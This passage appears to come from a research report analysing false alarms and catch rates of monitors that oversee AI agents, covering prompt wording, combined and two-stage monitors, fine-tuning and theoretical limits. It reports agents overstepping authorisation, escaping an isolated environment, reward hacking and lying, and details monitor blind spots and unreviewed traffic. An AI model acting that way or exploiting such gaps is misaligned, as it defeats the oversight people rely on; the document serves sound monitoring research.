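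This is the standard prompt of MonitoringBench, the set of attack transcripts on which Ben-Levi and colleagues tested their monitors. No published study appears to have compared it with a version without the budget or the warning against paranoia. Ben-Levi and colleagues do compare the action-only monitor with two-stage monitors that use other prompts, but those monitors also read the transcript differently, so the comparison doesn't show how the wording alone affects false alarms.

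I doubt that the 1% figure has much effect by itself. A monitor usually scores each transcript without seeing the others, so it can't determine which scores will be in the top 1%. The figure also doesn't match the test. Ben-Levi and colleagues set the threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate, and 1,037 of their 1,657 test transcripts contained attacks, while the top 1% would be about 17 transcripts.

In practice, the threshold keeps the monitor within its false-alarm budget, however the prompt is worded. If mentioning the budget in the prompt lowers every score by the same amount, resetting the threshold cancels the effect. The wording would help only if it lowered the scores of the most suspicious-looking honest transcripts more than those of attacks, or if it broke up ties at the top of the scale. Such ties left the monitor built on Sol 6.1 without a usable threshold for some agents. According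 to *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026), a monitor that flags anything can't have a false-alarm rate below the share of benign transcripts that get its maximum score. A prompt that warns against paranoia might produce fewer maximum scores, but one that warns against moderate scores could produce more.

Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI systems, came closest to testing such wording in *What makes a good monitoring prompt?* (2026). It started with a prompt of about 281 lines for rating an agent's misconduct from 1 to 10, then removed parts one at a time. Three models rated 1,094 transcripts with each version. Removing the written scoring guide increased the average error by 0.08 points, from a baseline of about 0.98, but the models still ranked the transcripts almost exactly as well as before. Removing a worked example had a similar, smaller effect.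 Such parts of a prompt seem to affect the level of the scores more than their order, but improving a monitor requires a better order once its users have reset the threshold.

Removing the instruction to reason through the transcript in writing was the only cut that clearly worsened the ranking. Deleting the lists of acceptable, unacceptable and borderline behaviour made no difference beyond noise. This is weak evidence that listing innocent mistakes in the prompt, as v3 does, does little to protect honest agents. But Apollo Research did not report false-alarm rates, and none of the parts it removed concerned an audit budget. Its reference ratings also came from AI models that had used the scoring guide, so the error measured after removing the guide partly reflects disagreement with the guide itself.

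A monitor can still make false accusations after being told that it may find nothing wrong. *Audit Without Verification* (2026) studied an AI auditor that reviews the work of a chain of AI agents. The auditor's prompt said that there might be no defect and that reporting none would then be correct. When the record contained no earlier complaint, the auditor almost never blamed an agent. But in chains built on Claude models, it blamed one in 62.6% of the faultless cases where another agent had already raised a false alarm, compared with only 40.4% of the cases with a real defect. A monitor whose input includes another system's warnings could have the same problem, even if its prompt says that there may be nothing wrong.

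### Prompts compared at the same false-alarm rate

Ben-Levi and colleagues tested one kind of wording at a fixed false-alarm rate, so a monitor could not score better just by flagging more transcripts. Their two-stage monitors receive hints about an agent's security-sensitive actions. In one experiment, another model added an explanation of how the agent might be trying to deceive the monitor, written in a neutral, measured or sceptical tone. The table gives the catch rates at a 5% false-alarm rate, on 200 benign and 200 attack transcripts.

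| Tone of the explanation | GPT-4.1-mini | Qwen3.6-Flash | GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 18% | 51% | 43% |
| Neutral | 31% | 47% | 42% |
| Measured | 16% | 58% | 54% |
| Sceptical | 14% | 56% | 60% |

A sceptical explanation raised GPT-5.4-mini's catch rate by 17 points with no increase in the false-alarm rate, so suspicious wording can improve a monitor. But GPT-4.1-mini, the weakest of the three, had a catch rate of 31% with the neutral tone and only 14% with the sceptical one. Its AUROC was nearly the same for both tones, at 0.72 and 0.71, so the sceptical tone must have worsened the ranking among the highest-scored transcripts, where a few honest ones determine the threshold.

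Ben-Levi and colleagues think a neutral tone protects weak monitors against false alarms. The numbers are compatible with that, but the published results don't show how the honest transcripts' scores changed. The threshold also depends on about ten of the 200 benign transcripts, so differences of a few points between tones could easily be chance.

The same team revised its prompts repeatedly on a separate set of 200 benign and 200 attack transcripts, and kept a change only if the whole system caught more attacks at a 5% false-alarm rate. This avoids the simplest mistake, keeping a prompt because it flags more transcripts, but the team could still have chosen a prompt that happens to suit that particular set.

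That risk grows as the search gets longer. Storf, Barton-Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents*, used 2,000 synthetic transcripts to choose prompts for detecting agents that covertly pursue their own goals. They then tested the chosen prompts on 7,500 runs of agents in real software environments. Half of the runs were benign, meaning nobody had given the agent a harmful second task. To account for false alarms, they focused on the part of the ROC curve where the false-alarm rate is below 20%.

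Simply trying several prompts worked as well on the new runs as heavy automated optimisation. Storf and colleagues found that further optimisation fitted the prompt to the synthetic transcripts without making it a better monitor elsewhere. A false-alarm rate just below 20% would still give most reviewers more false alarms than they could handle, so even this restricted measure counts some performance that nobody could use.

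*Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026) reports an apparent exception to the usual trade-off between catches and false alarms. Tuning raised the catch rate from 37.0% to 72.8% and cut the false-alarm rate from 13.2% to 5.9%. The system uses rules to decide when a language model should audit an agent's actions, and the tuning changed both the rules and the audit prompt. Without the rules, the language model caught 81.5% at a false-alarm rate of 11.8%. These figures imply a $d'$ of about 2.1 without the rules, 0.8 with the untuned rules and 2.2 after tuning. The tuning may therefore have mostly recovered the accuracy lost to the untuned rules, with far fewer audits than the system without rules needed. We can't tell how much of the gain came from the new prompt, because the experiment changed the prompt and the rules together.

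## What happens to false alarms when monitors are combined?

If one monitor doesn't perform well enough, a team can run several, such as different models, one model with different prompts, or a set of simple rules that runs before a language model. The share of honest transcripts flagged depends largely on how the team combines the monitors' judgements into one decision. Depending on the method, the same five monitors can flag a tenth of honest transcripts or almost none.

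### When any monitor can raise the flag

The most cautious rule flags a transcript if at least one monitor flags it. Suppose there are $k$ monitors, each with a false-alarm rate of $f$, and their mistakes are independent. An honest transcript gets through only if all of them pass it, so the combined false-alarm rate is

$$1 - (1 - f)^k .$$

Five independent monitors, each with a 2% false-alarm rate, have a combined rate of 9.6% if any one of them can raise the alarm. If all five must agree, the rate drops to $f^k$, where $f$ is each monitor's false-alarm rate and $k$ is the number of monitors. That is about three in a billion here, but the catch rate also falls sharply. The table below shows these two rules and two in between, for monitors with a $d'$ (the separation between honest and misbehaving scores) of 2. Each monitor alone catches 48% of misbehaving transcripts at a 2% false-alarm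 rate. The last column gives the catch rate of one such monitor whose threshold is set to match the group's false-alarm rate.

| Monitors that must flag | False-alarm rate | Catch rate | One monitor at the same false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one of five | 9.6% | 96% | 76% |
| At least two | 0.4% | 78% | 25% |
| At least three | 0.008% | 46% | 4% |
| All five | 0.0000003% | 3% | under 0.01% |

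Gains this large are unlikely in practice, because monitors that read the same transcript make many of the same mistakes. If the billing agent deletes a lock file that the task didn't mention, that deletion can raise all five monitors' scores. Five identical monitors would flag exactly the same transcripts as one. If the five monitors' scores have a correlation of 0.6 among transcripts of the same kind, the "at least one" rule gives a false-alarm rate of about 7% and a catch rate of about 78%. A single monitor at that false-alarm rate would catch 69%, so the advantage of combining monitors shrinks from 20 percentage points to about 9.

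A second check can add little to the first, as in an experiment on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In Claude Code's "auto mode", a classifier approves or blocks the agent's actions in place of the user. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among the agent's ordinary requests for permission. The testers blocked 143 of these commands and the classifier blocked 937. Of the 116 that the classifier allowed, the testers blocked only 6. They would have blocked about 16 if their mistakes had been independent of the classifier's. Letting either one block a command would therefore have raised the catch rate from the classifier's 89.0% to 89.6%.

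The experiment didn't measure false alarms, but Anthropic also reports that users reject 3% of permission requests in normal use. If most of those requests are harmless, a human veto could block up to 3% more of the agent's ordinary work to get those few extra catches.

A team can also end up with a second monitor by accident. In *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces*, the auditor was Claude Sonnet 5.5, and Anthropic's safety filter refused some audit requests because the transcripts contained harmful content. The researchers counted each refusal as a flag, so the filter acted as a second monitor. In the tuned version of their system, 14 of the 59 catches and one of the four false alarms depended on a refusal alone. That is a good ratio of catches to false alarms, but a team that copied the system with a different auditor might not get it.

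### Many checks on one transcript

The formula for several monitors also applies to one monitor that checks every step of a run. If the monitor's false-alarm rate is 0.1% per step, an honest agent has a 2.4% chance of at least one false alarm over 24 steps and a 26% chance over 300 steps.

Some monitors check far more often than once per step. SecurityWeek reported in August 2026 that OpenAI's activation classifiers, small programs that read a model's internal activity, inspect every token the model produces. Even at one false alarm per million tokens, a run of 30,000 tokens would have a 3% chance of a false alarm if the checks were independent. The checks aren't independent, because neighbouring tokens carry much of the same information. False alarms also tend to cluster in runs whose task calls for unusual steps, such as changing firewall settings. Both effects make the share of honest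 transcripts with a false alarm smaller than it would be with independent checks, so the only reliable way to find that share is to count how many whole transcripts are flagged.

A team can limit the accumulation of false alarms by requiring more than one mild warning before it flags a run. In *Efficient Auditing*, the auditor called each action benign, suspicious or malicious, and the system flagged a run after one "malicious" or three "suspicious" verdicts. The test runs came from workplace tasks in which harm could result from a malicious request or from carelessness. The researchers counted a run as safe if both a program that checked the final state and an AI judge found it safe, so the safe runs could include some where the agent received a harmful request and didn't carry it out.

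The part of the rule that raises an alarm on three mild warnings worked better on some tasks than on others. On the 149 test runs, it gave the tuned system eight extra catches and one extra false alarm. On 74 validation runs, which the researchers had set aside during tuning, it gave two extra catches and five extra false alarms, because some honest runs repeatedly drew "suspicious" verdicts.

The number of checks also matters. When the auditor examined every action, about eight per run instead of two or three, the same part of the rule added 16 catches and 3 false alarms on the test runs. A long run is more likely than a short one to reach a fixed count of three, so a threshold chosen on short honest runs will be too low for long ones.

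### Averaging the scores

A team can also average the monitors' suspicion scores and apply one threshold to the result, instead of counting flags. The scores must first be put on a common scale, or the monitor with the widest spread will dominate the average. This can be done, for example, by subtracting a monitor's average benign score from each of its scores and dividing by the standard deviation of its benign scores.

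Averaging helps because it cancels mistakes that the monitors don't share. If one monitor scores an honest transcript too high and another scores it too low, the average is about right. If both score it too high, the average is too high as well. For $k$ equally good monitors whose scores have a correlation of $r$ among transcripts of the same kind, the separation becomes

$$d'_{\text{average}} = d' \sqrt{\frac{k}{1 + (k-1)r}} .$$

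The next table applies this to five monitors with a $d'$ of 2.

| Correlation | $d'$ of the average | Catch rate at a 1% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.47 | 98% |
| 0.6 | 2.43 | 54% |
| 0.9 | 2.09 | 40% |
| One monitor alone | 2.00 | 37% |

With a correlation of 0.9, using five times the compute raises the catch rate by three percentage points. Adding more copies wouldn't help much, since even infinitely many would only reach a $d'$ of 2.11. Varying the monitors helps more. Two monitors with a correlation of 0.3 reach 2.48, which is better than five with a correlation of 0.6. Models from different developers, or monitors that read different parts of the transcript, may make less similar mistakes than repeated runs of one model. A team can measure how similar two monitors' mistakes are by comparing their scores on the same benign transcripts.

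The formula assumes that the monitors are equally good. When they aren't, a plain average can be worse than its best member. In Kucukkurt and Elasky's test, the results implied a $d'$ of 3.05 for Kimi K3 and 1.92 for GPT-5.6 Luna. If the two models' scores were independent, their average would have a $d'$ of about 3.5. At a correlation of 0.6 it would be 2.8, worse than Kimi alone. The average beats Kimi only when the correlation is below about 0.33. Giving Kimi more weight would avoid the loss, but the team would need labelled transcripts, separate from those in the final test, to choose the weights.

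Under the bell-curve model, averaging also beats the "at least one" rule. With five monitors, a correlation of 0.6 and a false-alarm rate of 7%, the average catches 82% and the "at least one" rule 78%. The result could reverse if each monitor specialises in a different kind of misbehaviour, because one score of 95 and four scores of 5 average only 23.

These figures for voting and averaging come from arithmetic, not from experiments with real monitors. An experiment would have to compare the group with its best single monitor at the same false-alarm rate.

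### A quick filter and a careful reviewer

Monitors can also work in series, with one that is cheap to run examining every transcript and a more expensive one examining only those the first flagged. The system flags a transcript only if both monitors flag it. Its false-alarm rate is therefore the first monitor's rate multiplied by the share of the first monitor's false alarms that the second also flags. Likewise, its catch rate is the first monitor's catch rate multiplied by the share of those catches that the second also flags.

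Claude Code's auto mode works this way, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives error rates for each stage. By default, Claude Code originally asked users before it ran a command or changed a file. Users accepted 93% of these requests, and many stopped reading them closely. In August 2026, auto mode became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. It allows edits inside the project folder and actions that can't change anything without a check. A classifier built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 examines all other actions, including shell commands and web requests.

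The classifier first answers yes or no in a single token, under an instruction to err on the side of blocking. If it decides to block, the same model examines the same input again with an instruction to reason carefully. Anthropic tested this on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions, 52 real "overeager" actions and 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data outside. An overeager agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorised. For example, one agent deleted remote branches of a code repository after a vague request to clean up old branches.

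| | False alarms, real traffic | Misses, overeager actions | Misses, synthetic attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Filter, then careful reasoning | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

On the real traffic, the reasoning step cut false alarms from 850 to 40. But it let through 39 of the 1,000 synthetic attempts that the filter had stopped. On the overeager actions, the catch rate fell from about 93% to 83%.

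The reasoning step probably did better than a stricter filter threshold, which would also have reduced both false alarms and catches. The implied $d'$ rises from 2.9 for the filter to 3.6 for the two stages together. Under the bell-curve model, the filter alone would catch only about 59% of overeager actions if its threshold were strict enough for a 0.4% false-alarm rate. The comparison is rough because there were only 52 overeager actions, and a 17% miss rate on so few cases is compatible with a true rate from about 9% to 30%. The 0.4% may also not hold for honest work that looks odd, because the honest actions were ordinary staff traffic, most of it presumably routine.

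Both stages use the same model and the same input, so the improvement comes from the extra reasoning and not from differences between the stages. The two-stage system blocks an action only if the reasoning step blocks it, so running that step on every action would catch at least as much, with at least as many false alarms. The filter saves computation because only 8.5% of ordinary actions need the reasoning step.

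In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. Anthropic's engineers tried to fix this by changing the prompt, but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. They also tried changing the classifier's input, which is normally the user's messages and the agent's actions. Adding the agent's own messages and the tool outputs made the classifier worse at detecting overeager actions. Removing the user's messages produced the fewest misses, but the classifier then blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

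The 0.4% false alarm rate applies to each action, so longer sessions are more likely to contain a false alarm. If errors were independent, an honest session with 100 checked actions would have a 33% chance of at least one, and a session with 300 would have a 70% chance. Auto mode can tolerate this because the agent usually only has to retry once after a false alarm. The system escalates to the user only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. The same error rate would be far more burdensome if each flag went to a human auditor.

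In August 2026, Anthropic reported that it had strengthened the classifier after tests by Apollo Research, mainly by giving it more information about the environment it protects. The miss rate on Apollo's synthetic attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic didn't report a new false-alarm rate, so the classifier could be missing fewer attacks partly because it blocks more of everything. At Gusto, a payroll software company, about 10% of sessions included a block, which Anthropic cites as evidence that auto mode has a real effect "without slowing legitimate tasks". But that figure combines correct blocks with false alarms, so it doesn't measure how often the classifier interrupted honest work.

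### What the filter drops

When a reviewer sees only the transcripts a filter flags, it can clear false alarms but can't catch misbehaviour the filter missed. If the filter catches 80% of misbehaviour, the two together catch at most 80%, even if the reviewer is perfect. Designers therefore make the filter sensitive and let the reviewer clear the false alarms.

*Efficient Auditing* filters actions with a set of rules, which can miss unsafe runs if they aren't sensitive enough. A full audit of every action caught ten unsafe test runs that the system with tuned rules missed. In five of them, the rules had skipped the action that triggered the flag. In the other five, the auditor examined the relevant actions but gave milder verdicts or too few "suspicious" ones. The tuned system also caught three runs that the full audit missed, which is possible because the two used different audit prompts.

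It is unclear whether the tuning reduces false alarms. They fell from nine to four on the 68 safe test runs but rose from four to eight on the 33 safe validation runs. Across both sets, false alarms went from 13 to 12 in 101 safe runs, while catches rose from 43 to 91 of 122 unsafe runs. That is still a large improvement, although many of the validation tasks had also appeared in the training data.

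OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 29, 2026) describes the longer series that the company uses for its own agents, with four automated layers followed by a human response. The first layer, according to NDTV Profit, is a set of activation probes that OpenAI tunes to catch as much as possible, even if that means more false alarms. An AI reviewer then reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use. If the reviewer finds something suspicious, an investigative agent reconstructs what happened and can run code to examine the evidence. For sensitive work, a final automated investigation compares the transcript with network logs and other records before deciding whether to alert a person.

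The later layers can clear honest agents because they have information that the earlier ones lack. For instance, a network log can show that a suspicious command never reached an outside system, which can't be learned from a second reading of the same transcript.

OpenAI also sends the reviewer a random 5% of the activity that the probes did not flag. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a Spanish-language news report on the post, it does this because it is still testing whether the probes detect unfamiliar kinds of misalignment. The sample recovers very little of what the probes miss. If 100 of 100,000 transcripts contain misbehaviour and the probes miss five of them, the sample would include one of those five about one time in four.

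The sample is more useful for finding a whole category of transcripts that the probes can't detect. If the same traffic contained 200 of these, about ten would reach the reviewer, and each would represent about 20 in the full traffic. Sampling also adds some false alarms. If the probes passed 80,000 honest transcripts, the sample would include 4,000 of them, and a reviewer with a 1% false-alarm rate would flag 40.

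For its most advanced training runs and its internal use of Codex, a coding agent, OpenAI skips the probes and sends everything to the reviewer. This removes the risk that the probes will miss something, but the reviewer must also examine every honest run. It checks each run at the end of every turn and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work, so false alarms can accumulate over a long run.

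When monitors run in series, activity that never reaches the first one is missed by all of them. Diario TI reports that the July incident at Hugging Face began during cybersecurity evaluations in which OpenAI had not switched on its misalignment monitors. METR and Redwood Research later tested an earlier version of the monitoring system and found that about 10% of the Codex traffic it should have covered might have gone unreviewed between May and July. Any traffic that went unreviewed had a catch rate of zero, however good the reviewer was. OpenAI has said that most of the weaknesses they found are now fixed.

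OpenAI also replayed the recorded behaviour from the Hugging Face incident through its expanded system, which alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first left their isolated environment. The replay tested detection of one known incident and didn't measure false alarms. According to Diario TI, OpenAI's post gives no numerical detection rates, so outsiders can't calculate how many false alarms each layer removes. Enough false alarms remain after all four layers that OpenAI lets only alerts from its most advanced training runs wake someone at night.

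## What happens to false alarms when a monitor is fine-tuned?

Fine-tuning changes the underlying model, unlike prompting or combining monitors. A team collects transcripts that it knows do or do not contain misbehaviour, shows them to the model, and adjusts its weights to make the correct verdicts more probable. The model may learn what misbehaviour looks like, or only something that accompanied misbehaviour in the training data.

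*How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?* (Martin and Roger, 2026) trained models to answer with only a 1 or 0 and used the probability of a 1 as the suspicion score. The training examples in *training deliberative monitors for black box scheming* also contain written reasons. A teacher model explains its verdicts on up to 8,700 transcripts, and another model grades the explanations, partly on whether they consider both sides. The monitor then learns to reproduce the highest-graded explanations.

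### One category or all of them

Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Instruct on their 153,581 samples using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. They went through the data once. They trained some versions on a single category of misbehaviour and one on the full set, then tested them all on answers that were not in the training data.

Training a monitor on safety violations in code cut its miss rate for that category from 59% to 0%, with a false-alarm rate of 3%. But the same monitor missed 86% of specification gaming in code. A monitor trained on sycophancy questions had few misses in almost every category, but flagged 64% to 93% of benign answers. Training on the full set lowered false alarms overall, but misses on specification gaming rose from 49% to 70%. The full set apparently contained no specification gaming, since Yang and colleagues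 describe that category as unseen.

They repeated the experiment with the larger Qwen3-8B and found the same pattern. The table shows Qwen3-8B's results on the two kinds of coding test. It also shows the separation that the bell-curve model implies for specification gaming.

| Training data | Safety violations caught | False alarms, safety test | Gaming caught | False alarms, gaming test | Implied $d'$, gaming |
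|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 40% | 57% | 47% | 0.3 |
| Safety violations in code | 99.7% | 3% | 10% | 1% | 1.1 |
| Sycophancy questions | 94% | 76% | 85% | 79% | 0.2 |
| Full set | 99.6% | 0.8% | 22% | 0.7% | 1.7 |

Yang and colleagues interpret the extra misses on specification gaming as a failure to generalise, but the false-alarm rates suggest that much of the change came from the monitor becoming much less willing to flag any code. After training on the full set, the 8B monitor caught far less gaming, but it also almost stopped flagging honest code. Training also seems to have made the monitor better at telling gaming from honest code. The model predicts that the untrained monitor, with a threshold strict enough for a 0.7% false-alarm rate, would catch between 1% and 2% of the gaming, compared with the trained monitor's 22%.

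This calculation is rough, because a false-alarm rate below 1% probably depends on very few answers. The two operating points could also lie on one ROC curve, but only if scores for gaming were about 2.5 times as spread out as scores for honest code. Training on the full set raised the implied separation in all six of the 8B monitor's test categories, not only gaming. At its own threshold, the monitor still misses 78% of the gaming. Lowering the threshold to allow 5% false alarms would raise the predicted catch rate to about 52%.

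The sycophancy-trained monitor had the opposite problem. It caught 85% of the gaming but also flagged 79% of the honest code, so it was barely better than chance.

### A monitor that expects guilt

A monitor can learn from its training set how common misbehaviour is, as well as what it looks like. Researchers often use equal numbers of misbehaving and benign examples. Storf and colleagues did this when they fine-tuned a monitor, and Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) used half lies and half truths in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*. A monitor trained this way can learn to start from a 50% chance that any transcript contains misbehaviour.

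Bayes' rule shows how to correct for this. Write $x$ for a transcript and $\pi$ for the prevalence of misbehaviour. Then

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{misbehaving}\mid x)}{P(\text{benign}\mid x)} = \ln\frac{P(x\mid\text{misbehaving})}{P(x\mid\text{benign})} + \ln\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}.$$

The left side is the log-odds that the agent misbehaved. The middle term measures the evidence in the transcript, and the last depends only on prevalence. The last term is zero at a prevalence of 50% and $\ln(0.01/0.99)$, or about −4.6, at 1%. A team that trains a monitor on transcripts of which half contain misbehaviour, and uses it where only 1% do, should therefore subtract 4.6 from the monitor's log-odds for every transcript.

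For example, a score of 0.90 corresponds to log-odds of 2.2. The correction lowers this to −2.4, or a probability of about 8%. A transcript must score 0.99 before the correction to have an even chance of containing misbehaviour. If 80% of the training examples had been misbehaving, the correction would be −6.0.

The effect on false alarms can be large. Suppose a monitor with a $d'$ of 2 flags a transcript whenever its estimated probability of misbehaviour exceeds 50%. If half its training transcripts contain misbehaviour, it catches 84% of misbehaviour and flags 16% of honest work. In 10,000 transcripts, of which 100 contain misbehaviour, it catches 84 of the 100 and raises about 1,570 false alarms. After the correction, the same monitor catches about 10 and raises about 5 false alarms. That threshold minimises total errors, but a team that considers a miss much worse than a false alarm would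 choose a lower one.

The correction can't improve the monitor's ranking of transcripts, because it subtracts the same amount from every transcript's log-odds. If $s$ is the original log-odds and $t$ is any threshold, then $s - 4.6 > t$ exactly when $s > t + 4.6$, so the ROC curve and the AUROC stay the same. A team that sets its threshold on benign transcripts can skip the correction, since it would flag the same transcripts either way. The correction matters when a team uses the monitor's yes-or-no verdicts directly or reads its scores as probabilities.

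The correction can't fix a monitor that has learned the wrong cues. At a threshold strict enough for 1% false alarms, the sycophancy-trained 8B monitor is predicted to catch about 2% of gaming. The correction also assumes that only prevalence differs between training and use. If real honest work is longer and messier than the benign training examples, the monitor will misjudge the evidence as well.

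It is unclear whether the training mix caused the false alarms in Yang and colleagues' experiment. They also trained the 8B model on sycophancy in reasoning problems. The monitor flagged 63% of benign answers on the code safety test when the samples included written reasoning, and 15% when they didn't. The content of the samples or the share of misbehaviour among them could explain the difference. Separating the two would require an experiment that varies the share while keeping the kinds of examples the same.

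Fine-tuning can also make the scores too coarse for any threshold to work well. Storf and colleagues trained Kimi K2.6 to give benign transcripts a 1 and scheming ones a 10. At the highest learning rate (which sets how much each batch of examples changes the weights), about 87% of its scores were 1 or 10 after 80 steps, and subtracting a constant doesn't separate transcripts that have the same score.

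Gentler training avoided this but brought little benefit. The fine-tuned Kimi scored 0.907 on the measure for false-alarm rates below 20%, where 1 is perfect and 0.1 is chance. The best of 15 prompts did about as well without fine-tuning, with a 95% interval from 0.897 to 0.917. Storf and colleagues tested only simple training recipes on one model and regard the result as a lower limit on what fine-tuning could achieve.

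### What a monitor learns instead of misbehaviour

In the sycophancy category of AutoMonitor-Bench, every misbehaving answer is factually wrong and every benign answer is correct. Yang and colleagues built the training data on the same principles. A monitor could therefore get every example right by checking whether the answer is correct, without using the misleading hint. In real use, it would flag any honest agent that made a mistake. The benchmark couldn't reveal this problem, because its test answers follow the same pattern.

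A monitor could also use topic as another shortcut. Yang and colleagues required both a benign and a misbehaving answer to every request in the test set, but they dropped this requirement for the training set to make it larger. If most training requests about a crime came with harmful answers, a monitor could learn to flag any mention of that crime, even in a refusal to help. Both shortcuts could plausibly explain false alarms, but no experiment has isolated either one.

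Hopkins and colleagues provide better evidence that fine-tuned monitors learn narrow cues, because they report AUROC, which doesn't depend on the threshold. They collected lies from language models in 12 settings, such as denying an ability or giving a false reason for an answer. They then fine-tuned models on half the types of lie to say whether they had lied. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types included in training, but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on new types.

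Under the bell-curve model, at a 5% false-alarm rate, a detector with an AUROC of 0.95 catches about 75% of lies, while one with an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.75 catches only about 18% to 24%. Someone who tested the detector only on familiar lies would greatly overestimate its catch rate, and correcting for prevalence wouldn't fix that error.

Superficial similarity predicted whether training would transfer better than the type of lie did. Training on false claims of being unable to handle ASCII characters helped with deliberate underperformance at chess, where the model also pretends to lack an ability. Training on factual lies didn't help with role-play. Combining more datasets didn't improve results on new types of lies.

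Hopkins and colleagues suggest several causes but did not test them separately. One is that a model may be unable to inspect the reasons for its own answer, in which case training it to report them can't work. Another is that some labels were wrong. GPT-5 changed about a quarter of the labels when it reviewed them with full information about how the answers were produced. A detector trained on such data may learn to recognise agreement with the user instead of deceit.

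### From one kind of behaviour to the next

Training can transfer when the new behaviour is close to the old one. Martin and Roger trained Qwen3 models on conversations in which users did or did not seek help with cyber attacks. They then asked the models whether AI agents in separate transcripts had taken dangerous actions. The training improved AUROC by 75% as much as training directly on agent transcripts did. *SHADE Arena* also reports that fine-tuning GPT-4o on human-written monitoring responses significantly improved its results on new tasks.

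These successes don't necessarily conflict with the failures. Martin and Roger's cyber-attack data and agent transcripts may have more in common than a factual lie and a role-play do. Their models also received a new prompt that stated the new question, which could have helped them apply what they had learned to it.

Martin and Roger also found that fine-tuning can make a monitor follow its prompt less closely, in two ways. A model trained to detect cyber attacks began to flag chemical harms and misinformation, even when the prompt asked only about cyber attacks. When asked "is the user French?", the model still tended to answer yes if the user had requested help with a cyber attack. A fine-tuned monitor might likewise ignore a prompt that tells it not to flag certain honest actions, and so keep raising false alarms. Martin and Roger largely fixed both problems by training the model on general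 instructions afterwards, which only slightly reduced its ability to detect cyber attacks.

It is harder to know whether monitors trained on misbehaviour that researchers requested can recognise misbehaviour that agents learn by themselves. Storf and colleagues gave their test agents harmful side tasks, and Yang and colleagues used misleading hints. An agent that discovers during training that cheating is rewarded may behave differently from one told to cheat. According to Kezendirane, a 2026 study by Li and colleagues found that monitors trained on prompted reward hacks often fail on hacks that arise in training. He doesn't say whether the monitors missed more hacks, raised more false alarms, or both.

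*hacktrace* (2026) trains a monitor to detect reward hacking while a model writes code. It notes similar doubts about probes trained on another model's behaviour. It also describes an earlier method that labels each run by whether a hacking model or a control model produced it. This labels the hacking model's honest runs as hacks, so a monitor might learn to recognise that model's style. *hacktrace* instead takes its labels from hidden tests and a judge, neither of which the monitor sees.

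Hidden tests need this kind of second opinion because honest code can fail them too. Kezendirane notes that EvilGenie, a reward-hacking benchmark, found that such tests misclassify some legitimate but incorrect solutions as hacks. A monitor trained on those labels would learn to flag honest failures.

Training on correctly labelled honest failures could teach a monitor that bad work alone isn't evidence of misbehaviour. Kezendirane's replay method can produce such examples, although he used them only to test prompted monitors. One of Storf and colleagues' methods for generating synthetic transcripts can include instructions for benign agents to act clumsily or make accidental errors. *Investigating CoT Monitorability in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) puts false alarms themselves into the training data. It pairs good monitor reports with bad ones, including reports that flagged a correct answer,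 to train the monitor to prefer the good ones. No published experiment appears to have compared otherwise identical monitors trained with and without honest failures, so it's unclear how many false alarms these examples would prevent or how many more cases of misbehaviour the monitor would miss.

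## Can a monitor catch more without flagging more honest work?

Fine-tuning on the right examples raised the implied separation of some monitors, so catching more doesn't always mean flagging more honest work. Switching models can also help, since many of the 22 monitors Yang and colleagues tested missed more and raised more false alarms than another one did.

### The limit set by the transcript

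No monitor can avoid false alarms altogether if honest and misbehaving agents sometimes produce the same transcript. Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, gives a limit for any monitor that reads a single transcript, however capable it is. In the terms used here,

$$\text{catch rate} - \text{false-alarm rate} \le \mathrm{TV}.$$

The total variation distance (TV) measures how much the transcripts of misbehaving agents differ from those of honest ones. It is 0 if both kinds of agent produce any given transcript equally often, and 1 if no transcript could come from both. If TV is 0.5, a monitor that flags 1% of honest transcripts can catch at most 51% of misbehaviour.

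Xu tested how close language models come to this limit, using short conversations in which an assistant gives a customer personal data. In a violation, the data belongs to someone else. When TV was 0, all nine models did no better than chance, as the limit requires. When TV was 1, the leaked value was always of the wrong kind, such as a blood type given as a delivery address. A 20-line program separated violations from honest conversations perfectly in this case, but the models' catch rate exceeded their false-alarm rate by only about 22 points on average, out of a possible 100.

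One extra sentence in the prompt, asking whether the value was of the right kind, widened that difference from 18 to 68 points in the seven models that Xu tested with and without it. The sentence had no effect when the transcripts contained no evidence. Several models had been giving nearly the same verdict on everything, so part of the improvement may have come from better-placed thresholds, but catches still rose far more than false alarms.

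Better instructions can't give a monitor information that the transcript lacks. Xu tested monitors on cases that no single transcript could settle, and gave them a second run of the same request with another customer's data changed. With a rule for comparing the two runs, the monitors averaged 90% balanced accuracy. When Xu asked them to imagine the second run instead, they stayed at 50%. The same limit applies to sabotage by agents, but the percentages may not carry over because these were data leaks in artificial conversations.

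### A more capable model on the same inputs

In his second study, Kezendirane gave the 60 order-matching runs from his first study to Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a more capable model from Google. It received the same inputs as the 8B monitor, which had caught either 4 of 14 exploit attempts with no false alarms on honest failures, or 13 of 14 with 20 false alarms. The table shows Gemini's results for both prompts, with and without the structured notes on each change the agent made.

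| Prompt and input | Exploit attempts caught | Honest failures flagged | AUROC | Implied $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v5, with notes | 9 of 14 | 1 of 35 | 0.80 | 2.1 |
| v3, with notes | 6 of 14 | 1 of 35 | 0.84 | 1.6 |
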